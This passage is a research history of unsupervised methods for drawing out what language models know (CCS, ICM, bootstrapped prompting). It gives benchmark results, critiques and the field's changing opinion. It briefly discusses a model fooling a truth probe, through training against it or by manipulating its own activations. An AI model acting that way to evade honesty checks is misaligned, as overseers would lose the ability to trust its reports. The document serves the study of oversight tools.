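The sum measures mutual predictability. To compute each term, the experimenters put all the other examples and their labels in the prompt and record the probability the model gives to the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$. If the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises, such as mathematical correctness, each one should be easy to predict from the rest. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "True".

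Mutual predictability carries most of the weight, because $\alpha$ is usually 50. If the model gives each of three labels a probability of 0.9, the sum of the logarithms is −0.32, compared with −2.08 for probabilities of 0.5. After multiplication by 50, the difference is 88 points, while a contradictory pair costs one or two. Maximising the score alone therefore leaves many contradictions in place, and the search has a separate step to remove them:

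1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Choose another example, preferably one with a logical link to those already labelled, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. For each contradictory pair, try the consistent combinations of labels and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the new labels if the score has risen. If it has changed by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep them only with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

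The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. The search has a 61 per cent chance of accepting a 5-point loss at the start, but only about a 2 per cent chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting worse labels early helps it recover from a bad start. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

This robustness points to a difference from CCS, which separates claims into two groups without identifying which is true. ICM uses the words "True" and "False" in the prompt, and the model already associates each word with certain claims. A labelling with every answer reversed can be just as consistent, but the model should assign it a lower probability.

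Wen and colleagues tested ICM on solutions to school-level maths problems (GSM8K), answers to the misconception questions in TruthfulQA, and Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 for the maths problems and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two.

| Dataset | CCS (%) | ICM (%) | Training on reference labels (%) |
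|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The reference labels are correct answers for the first two datasets and the judgments of individual human annotators for Alpaca. Wen and colleagues reported the accuracy of CCS at its best layer and in the better of its two orientations. This favoured CCS, because both choices require the correct answers. ICM did not have this advantage, and its accuracy was still 10 to 28 points higher.

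The table compares two complete procedures, so it doesn't show how much of ICM's gain over CCS comes from its different notion of consistency. ICM's figures come from models fine-tuned on up to 2,560 labelled examples, while CCS fitted a linear probe to an unchanged model. ICM also had the advantage of using information about which answers belonged to the same question.

Removing logical consistency made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always led the search to give every example the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the method's success to mutual predictability, much as earlier critics had attributed the success of CCS to its contrast pairs rather than its loss.

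In one experiment, the model saw two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the one more likely to be by the man. Human annotators were right only 60 per cent of the time. ICM reached about 80 per cent, the same as training on the correct labels. Because people often answer wrongly, this task can show that a method recovers more than what people would say, which the original CCS datasets could not. However, ICM recovered a statistical pattern in writing, which is quite different from a belief that the model holds against human opinion.

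The researchers also trained a reward model, which scores an assistant's responses during training, on 5,000 comparisons labelled by a variant of ICM. On average, an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this reward model matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another Claude model did the scoring.

### Whether coherent labels escape the critique

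Wen and colleagues state that mutual predictability addresses the finding by Farquhar and colleagues that many prominent features can satisfy logical consistency. Mutual predictability rules out most of the arbitrary labellings in the first theorem, because a random assignment of "True" and "False" to 1,000 questions has no pattern, so the model cannot predict one label from the others. But the features in the planted experiments had a pattern. If every label recorded whether Alice agreed with an answer, the model could easily predict each label from the rest.

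ICM has information that CCS lacked, because the prompt describes the task and the label words have meanings. This should favour truth over "banana", but it may not be enough when the competing feature is very easy to predict, and none of the experiments planted such a feature. Wen and colleagues did build a task on which ICM had to fail, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connected a poem's quality with the sun. The experiment confirms that ICM finds concepts already prominent in the model, whether or not the user wants them.

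*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes this dependence theoretically, treating ICM and several related methods as ways of maximising, at least approximately, the joint probability that a model assigns to its own answers. One of its theorems states that such methods succeed when the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before the search, closely approximates the process that generated the data. That condition is also hard to check for questions nobody can answer.

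Simpler methods may achieve much of the same effect. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested several in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. One of them, bootstrapped prompting, puts the model's predictions into the prompt as examples for the next round of predictions, and repeats this a few times. Its labels were often about as accurate as those of ICM and took much less computation to produce. The simple methods nearly matched training on correct labels when the training set had about 2,000 examples, but not when it had about 30,000, probably because large training runs teach a model new things as well as drawing out what it knows. The paper also warns that these techniques may fail where people's false beliefs are consistent and prominent.

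### Three challenges and two hopes

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a range of methods under three conditions likely to arise in real use: competing prominent features, unbalanced training data and questions without a definite answer. Besides CCS and PCA, they included bootstrapped prompting and an "easy-to-hard" probe, trained on labelled, simple number comparisons and applied to the harder task. They did not run ICM; the closest method they tested was bootstrapped prompting. For the fully unsupervised probes, they again used the correct answers to choose the better orientation.

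Problems similar to those with planted features and political statements, where nearly all the methods followed political leaning instead of factual correctness, also appeared with news-site comments labeled separately for toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the predictions of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual explicitness labels, or better. Clearly naming the desired concept in the prompt therefore does not reliably prevent a method from following a different one, which weakens the main reason for expecting label-search methods to do better than CCS.

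On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did at least as well when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on a balanced set. In theory they should have done worse, because normalisation should erase the truth signal when every training solution is wrong. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it. Both methods did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, as expected.

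A more realistic task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, as they might be for someone looking for rare misbehaviour, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which does not use those examples, reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues add that unsupervised methods were weak even on the balanced data, partly because of prominent features such as answer length.

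For the third challenge, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. They measured what share of the variance in the scores came from the maths, with 50 per cent meaning equal confidence on both. Every method not given the correct labels stayed below 60 per cent, including some that ranked the maths solutions well. Bootstrapped prompting classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, so its labels were mutually predictable but followed something other than truth. Canavan and colleagues admit that mixing maths with politics is not very realistic.

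They hoped for improvement in two ways. The first was to combine unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, for instance by adding the CCS loss on the hard questions to a supervised loss on the easy ones. The unsupervised part would find the candidate features, and the labels would exclude the wrong ones. This resembles Burns's plan to use a few bits of information to pick truth from a short list.

The second hope was that in a combination of 128 or 256 probes, at least some would track the right feature. One version reversed any probe that disagreed with the current majority on more than half of the examples. Another, which draws on both hopes, weighted the probes by their performance on the easy task, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on that task counts about 55 times as much as one at chance. If most of the probes follow the same wrong feature, a majority vote will follow it too.

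No method did well on all three challenges. The combined methods sometimes helped, but the combinations of PCA probes that had succeeded on the political statements failed on the news comments. The researchers also tried cluster normalisation on part of their material and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

Most of the 2023 critique therefore still applies to the newer methods. Cluster normalisation can remove a distractor if the groups happen to follow it, and the eigenvalues can reveal that there are several competing features, but both methods still select features by prominence. ICM is considerably more accurate than CCS on standard benchmarks, and it might resist distractors better than its less compute-intensive stand-in. But nobody working on these methods has shown that one recovers the model's own knowledge when it conflicts with a widespread, consistent belief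 that the model can easily predict. High accuracy on TruthfulQA comes close to showing this, since its questions target common misconceptions, but experts know the answers, and a model can learn from its training text which beliefs experts reject.

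## How researchers' opinion of the method rose and fell

Burns and colleagues released their preprint on 7 December 2022. By 18 December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind who had hoped to use CCS thought it more than 95 per cent likely that the method would not directly help anyone carry out an alignment strategy. Opinion generally turned against the method in little more than a year, although some alignment researchers had doubts within weeks of the preprint and others were still working on related methods in 2026.

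### Excitement in the first months

Early press coverage was favourable. Synced's *Finding Truth in LLMs*, published about a week after the preprint, reported that CCS beat the models' own answers by four points on average, halved the sensitivity to wording and stayed accurate even when prompts led models to answer wrongly. The article mentioned no limitations, although the misleading prompts had clearly lowered the accuracy of only one model.

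Alignment researchers were enthusiastic too. The fullest account comes from Lawrence Chan, who about a year later reviewed the paper and Burns's companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. Chan recalled that OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about the paper and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field and one of its best-known pessimists, called it "Very Dignified Work!" Chan had expected the method to fail, and the positive results surprised him and many others.

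The DeepMind researchers explained why they had liked CCS in *Discussion: Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, the companion post to the critique by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023). They especially liked that it needs no labels, because people labeling what a model knows can easily confuse it with what they know themselves, or with what they merely think the model knows. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers said the team had initially planned to apply CCS to models trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for what it does. The team wanted to study how coherent beliefs develop as a model becomes more of an agent, but ran into problems with CCS before getting that far.

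Other people soon wanted to work on CCS. Within seven weeks of the preprint, an alignment forum published an interview with Burns (17 January 2023) and a request for comments on possible ways to extend the paper (25 January). EleutherAI said on its project page about eliciting latent knowledge that it was building on CCS. After DeepMind's post appeared, one of the forum's curators wrote that people had often named CCS as one of the biggest recent advances in "prosaic" alignment, which is the alignment of systems built with existing techniques. The curator knew of "dozens of people" who had wanted to start research in this direction.

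Chan, the curator and the DeepMind researchers all described the early enthusiasm only after the main critiques had appeared, and the contrast with what followed may have made the early hopes look higher than they were. The curator dated the interest to the last "year or two", but CCS was then only about a year old. The accounts of Yudkowsky's praise and OpenAI's excitement are second-hand, from Chan.

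These researchers also knew one another's work. The DeepMind researchers thanked Burns and several of his other critics for discussions and comments, and Chan thanked Stephen Casper, a co-author of one of the follow-up papers he discussed. Their agreement is good evidence that well-known alignment researchers took CCS seriously, but not of how many did or what people elsewhere in machine learning thought. There is less evidence from outside this group, though the paper's acceptance at the International Conference on Learning Representations and a follow-up by researchers at ETH Zürich and Bloomberg show some wider interest.

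### Why the paper spread

In a reply to Chan's review, a commenter suggested three reasons for the paper's popularity. The report on eliciting latent knowledge had come out only a year earlier, so the problem was still new and exciting. Interpretability was arguably the leading direction in alignment research, with Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research investing heavily in it. CCS also expressed the idea of truth in clear mathematics, which appealed to a community that had long been interested in human rationality.

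Another commenter disagreed with the label "interpretability" and preferred "model internals research". Training a CCS probe doesn't help a person understand the model any more than training any other probe to classify statements as true or false. A method that uses a model's internal activations can seem to explain the model even when it only produces a classifier.

The importance of the problem made the paper attractive even though the method's accuracy was modest. In December 2022, a blogger wrote that solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge would dwarf every other achievement in AI safety, because we could then ask a system whether it was planning to kill us. The blogger thought that CCS was the right kind of method for solving the problem, and that it would have been just as interesting with no gain in accuracy because it was a new way to get knowledge out of a model.

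The mathematics was also part of the appeal. One reader of Scott Emmons's argument about contrast pairs recalled that the loss function had had "some mystique". It seemed to let researchers specify what they wanted by listing its properties, much as programmers can test software by checking rules that every correct output must obey. The reader gave up that hope after seeing that PCA on the same pairs recovers nearly all of the method's performance.

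The history of the method makes this less surprising. In a comment under Burns's companion post, a co-author of the paper explained how the team had arrived at CCS. They began with a strong intuition that something of the kind should be possible, but their first experiments showed no sign of it. A version based on PCA then started to work some of the time. The researchers noticed that a good direction was often among the top two principal components, and relying so heavily on variance seemed odd. This led them to bimodal salience search, the clustering method that ignores scale. The co-author began to interpret these methods as a search for consistent directions only afterwards, and further experiments led to CCS.

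Burns and colleagues began with the logic of negation and introduced the clustering methods later, as a comparison. This is a normal way to write a paper, but it encouraged readers to credit the logic with results that simpler methods had already nearly matched.

### Warnings that came with the praise

The blogger who had praised CCS published a promised second post with criticisms the same month, *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*. The blogger accepted that a model's own knowledge might produce a stronger signal than other truth-like features, but wanted an experiment to verify this, and also raised the possibility that CCS works only on factual questions. A year later, the DeepMind researchers tested something close to the first point with their planted features.

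Burns's readers raised other doubts. He had written that researchers neglected unsupervised methods because making a model honest without supervision seemed impossible, and that the paper showed this intuition was basically wrong. One commenter was keen to see more work of this kind but called the claim something of an overstatement, because supervised and unsupervised methods both depend on how simply a model represents truth. The commenter was also unsurprised that CCS could compete with a model's own answers, because the activations probably contain features very similar to what the model is about to output.

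The same commenter said that CCS closed about half the gap between the models' answers and the supervised probe. The paper's averages give a lower figure, 24 or 40 per cent depending on the baseline. Even a careful reader could therefore slightly overestimate the results.

Another commenter worried about developers training a model against the probe. Burns wanted to exploit any helpful structure that neural networks happen to have, such as a simple direction for truth. But if a developer rewards a model whenever the probe rates its statements as true, training may change the activations until the probe gives that rating whether or not the statements are true. The commenter considered this more important than the possibility that a model might deliberately manipulate its own activations. A fragile probe could still be useful for checking other techniques, as long as developers didn't train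 models much against it.

Burns listed most of the limits that critics later examined, but he did so in the companion post, and many readers probably saw only the paper or a summary of it. Chan found the post substantially more nuanced than the paper and wished that more academic researchers would write such posts. Burns also gave readers reasons for optimism in the post. He described unsupervised methods as surprisingly powerful and underexplored, saw many easy ways to improve CCS, and encouraged other alignment researchers to be less attached to approaches based on human feedback.

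### Projects that built on CCS

Apart from the re-analyses, several groups tried to extend the method. Bashkansky and colleagues adapted it to autoregressive models in a 2023 workshop paper. In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (September 2023), Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to ranking items, such as countries by size or product reviews by how positive they are.

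A ranking task supplies its own training data. A list of eight items contains 28 pairs, so a probe can learn from a single list instead of a large set of yes-no questions. Stoehr and colleagues first used the CCS loss on questions about pairs of items, but this requires running the model on every pair. They therefore also fed it one item at a time, with prompts like "The size of China is" followed by a blank, and compared the resulting scores afterwards. One of their losses for two items with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ is

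$$\min\left\{\max(0,\ s_A - s_B + m),\ \max(0,\ s_B - s_A + m)\right\},$$

where $m$ is the smallest acceptable gap. With $m = 0.2$, scores of 0.7 and 0.4 have a loss of zero, while scores of 0.5 and 0.45 have a loss of 0.15. The loss doesn't depend on which item comes first. Like CCS, the method therefore can't tell which end of the ranking is the top.

It also shares the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues proved for CCS. Any scores that keep the items far enough apart satisfy this loss, so a ranking of countries by wealth would satisfy it as well as one by size. Only the wording of the prompt, and whatever it makes prominent in the activations, favours the intended order. Comparing items in pairs can also produce contradictions, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so the researchers designed another loss that is computed over the whole list at once.

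The ranking probes did better than prompting across six datasets on DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), both very small models by the standards of 2023. The gains were less clear on the larger MPT-7B (seven billion parameters), where the probes did at least as well as prompting.

A project for a Stanford course on language processing had less success. In *Adapting the Contrast-Consistent Search Method to Multiclass Classification*, Zancaneli, Hernández and Pfeffer extended CCS to multiple-choice questions, encouraged by what they called promising initial results. They completed each question with each option in turn and trained the probe to make the options' probabilities add up to one. Most questions had four options, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right. In the first rounds of experiments, their method averaged 23 to 26 per cent, and a probe trained with labels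 averaged 27 to 32 per cent.

After trying different models, loss weights and training settings, the students reached 36.2 per cent accuracy with their version of CCS. Their abstract gives a best accuracy of 43.6 per cent, but the detailed results show that this came from the supervised probe. The students suspected that their models were too small for such difficult questions. If so, the project shows little about CCS, because CCS can only find answers that a model represents. The project does show that the method attracted students as well as established researchers, and that these students had difficulty making the improvements Burns expected to be easy.

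In spring 2023, EleutherAI tried to improve on CCS. Besides consistency under negation, EleutherAI used the idea that a consistent person should find a statement about as likely as its paraphrases. Researchers in image recognition similarly train a classifier on altered versions of a picture, since the alterations don't change what it depicts. EleutherAI called the method VINC, after the variance, invariance and negative covariance it rewards. A later version did not improve convincingly on simpler methods.

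Work on software for the method continued after enthusiasm for it had faded. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose et al., 2025) describes a package for training and comparing CCS, VINC and supervised probes. The paper has 17 authors, including Fabien Roger, whose re-analysis had cast doubt on the original results, and its funders include the Long-Term Future Fund and SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The package replaces the original optimiser with a faster one and adds a step to handle CCS probes, which can come out reversed. By default, it trains a VINC probe rather than a CCS probe.

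The authors submitted their description of the package on 9 December 2023, six days before DeepMind published its critique, and the journal published it on 21 October 2025. In the published text, they call unsupervised probing promising but acknowledge that current methods "still face challenges", citing the critique among other work. Most of the work was two years old by then, so its publication in 2025 doesn't indicate a revival of interest in CCS.

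### The retreat

Roger had already tried to moderate expectations on 13 March 2023, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. He called the research direction promising but thought people had got a bit carried away by the original experiments. The argument then was about how to interpret the results, but nine months later the DeepMind researchers doubted that the method had a future.

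Farquhar and colleagues polled five of the six people who wrote their critique. The respondents were more than 95 per cent confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with alignment strategies, and 70 per cent confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They had worked on the project together, so their answers are not five independent opinions. The first figure covers only direct use in an alignment strategy, not whether CCS can find right answers on ordinary datasets, which it often did in their own experiments.

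The researchers wrote that they had basically returned to what they believed before CCS. They thought a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge was somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", and that partial solutions were hard but possible. They didn't claim to have shown that the problem is impossible to solve. They were disappointed that CCS gave no evidence that the problem was easier than expected, as it had once seemed to.

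They also stopped putting time into it. When a reader objected that Chinchilla, their main model, hadn't been trained to act as an assistant or agent, one of the researchers agreed that this was a significant limitation and said a new study would use matching versions of Google's Gemini models with and without such training. But given the results so far, the team didn't think the work was worth the time it would take from other projects. In April 2024, Vikrant Varma still discussed the research on AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety, but introduced CCS as "a very early proposed direction" for eliciting latent knowledge.

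Chan had finished his review by mid-January 2024, as part of the forum's annual effort to decide which older posts have held up. He gave Burns's post a high rating but not the highest. He credited the paper with bringing unsupervised knowledge discovery to a wider audience and showing that fairly simple techniques can make progress on it. He also praised Burns for doing experiments when others were sceptical. But he thought the paper somewhat overstated its results, and that CCS in its original form no longer looked particularly promising for eliciting knowledge.

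Chan spent about eight hours on the review, half of them rereading the paper and earlier work. He warned that probing was not his speciality and that he was relying on other people's results. His verdict is therefore a useful summary of what informed researchers thought at the time, but not an independent test of the method.

Chan still encouraged more research on the problem. The positive results had persuaded him that the simplest approach is worth trying and doing well, even if it seems certain to fail, because it may succeed or fail in an informative way. He guessed that language models contain no single direction for truth, and that linear probes would probably not work in the worst cases Christiano and colleagues had in mind. He thought the probes might work in more typical cases, and that only experiments could show how well.

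A commenter on the review criticized the community more harshly than the paper. The commenter thought many people had "dramatically overrated" the results, misunderstood what Burns and colleagues did and why it worked, and expected the method to work in many cases where it doesn't. The commenter considered the ideas in Burns's post good and fairly original, but believed this mistaken impression of the experiments had made them spread much further than they otherwise would have.

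The commenter who had listed the reasons for the paper's popularity agreed that people overrated it, but thought they did so no more than with other work that had "gone viral" in the same community. The first commenter accepted this, but thought the misconceptions about CCS had done more lasting damage, probably because the underlying ideas held up and kept people interested.

Nobody in this exchange compared CCS with another popular paper, so we can't tell from it whether the reaction was unusual. The claim that people overrated the results has more support. The press coverage omitted the weak points of the misleading-prompt experiment, many readers attributed to the consistency loss results that came from the contrast pairs, and the curator remembered people ranking a method with 71 per cent accuracy among the biggest advances of recent years.

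### Where the effort went next

The forum's list of posts and comments that link to Burns's companion post roughly shows how quickly attention faded. The latest entry is from 18 April 2024. The counts below treat a post that appeared on two forums as one.

| Period | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2 | 2 |
| January to June 2023 | 9 | 3 |
| July to December 2023 | 5 | 2 |
| January to April 2024 | 2 | 1 |

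All nine posts from the first half of 2023 appeared by 20 April. Two of the later posts are only forum-wide lists, one showing the most-linked posts and the other the results of the annual vote. Links to Burns's post therefore became less frequent well before DeepMind published its critique. Some of this decline would be expected for any forum post, since most readers come across it when it is new. People writing about CCS later could also have linked to the paper or one of the critiques instead, so the numbers measure attention to one post more than interest in the method.

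Two of the later entries, from December 2023 and March 2024, concern weak-to-strong generalisation. Researchers on this topic study whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than the weaker model, as a future system might have to when it learns from people who know less than it does. Burns was first author on OpenAI's December 2023 paper on the subject. Like his earlier work, it concerns systems that people can't fully supervise, but it allows labels with mistakes in them, whereas CCS was an attempt to do without labels.

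Other researchers kept the probes but changed how they trained and tested them. CCS was only one of several methods in the work on quirky models that Mallen and Belrose first published in the same month. The quirky models also gave researchers a better way to test such methods, which Burns had said was needed.

Research on methods that need no labels continued under the name "unsupervised elicitation". Burns and Jan Leike both co-wrote the 2025 research on mutually predictable labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of that research by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports that they trained a chat assistant from the base model of Claude Haiku 3.5 without human supervision, and that it outperformed a similar assistant trained with human supervision. Roger, who had once examined CCS's failures, co-wrote *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary that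 Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues published on 5 March 2026. Researchers had mostly given up on CCS by then, but several of the people involved, including its inventor, Burns, and one of its first critics, Roger, still cared about the problem.

Both of these projects used CCS as a baseline, an older method to compare new ones against. Researchers also use it as a baseline for detecting hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models produce. In June 2026, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four models. The datasets range from trivia questions to summaries, computer code and the use of software tools. Each detector scores the model's answers, and a good one gives false answers higher scores than correct ones. The table shows the AUROC on question answering, averaged over up to eight datasets, for CCS and four other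 detectors.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (supervised probe) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND (unsupervised, uses activations) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| CCS | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer is under the model that generated it, so it requires no training and no access to the activations. CCS did worse than perplexity on every model, and on three of the four it had the lowest score of all the detectors. Its average on Llama-3.2-3B over all 17 datasets was 0.567, below the 0.580 that came from asking the model how confident it was. MIND averaged 0.755 on the same model. Since MIND doesn't need labels either, the lack of labels can't by itself explain why CCS did so badly.

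On questions about scientific theorems, CCS scored 0.75 with Llama-3.1-8B, ahead of the supervised probe at 0.70, but the supervised probe was well ahead on the other three models. On the use of software tools, CCS stayed between 0.51 and 0.55, while the supervised probe scored at least 0.86.

Li and colleagues tested CCS on a task Burns and colleagues did not design it for. They mostly scored free-form answers, which have no ready-made opposite, and by default averaged the activations over all the tokens of an answer instead of using the last one. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well CCS would do on its original questions with newer models, but they give someone choosing a hallucination detector in 2026 little reason to pick it.
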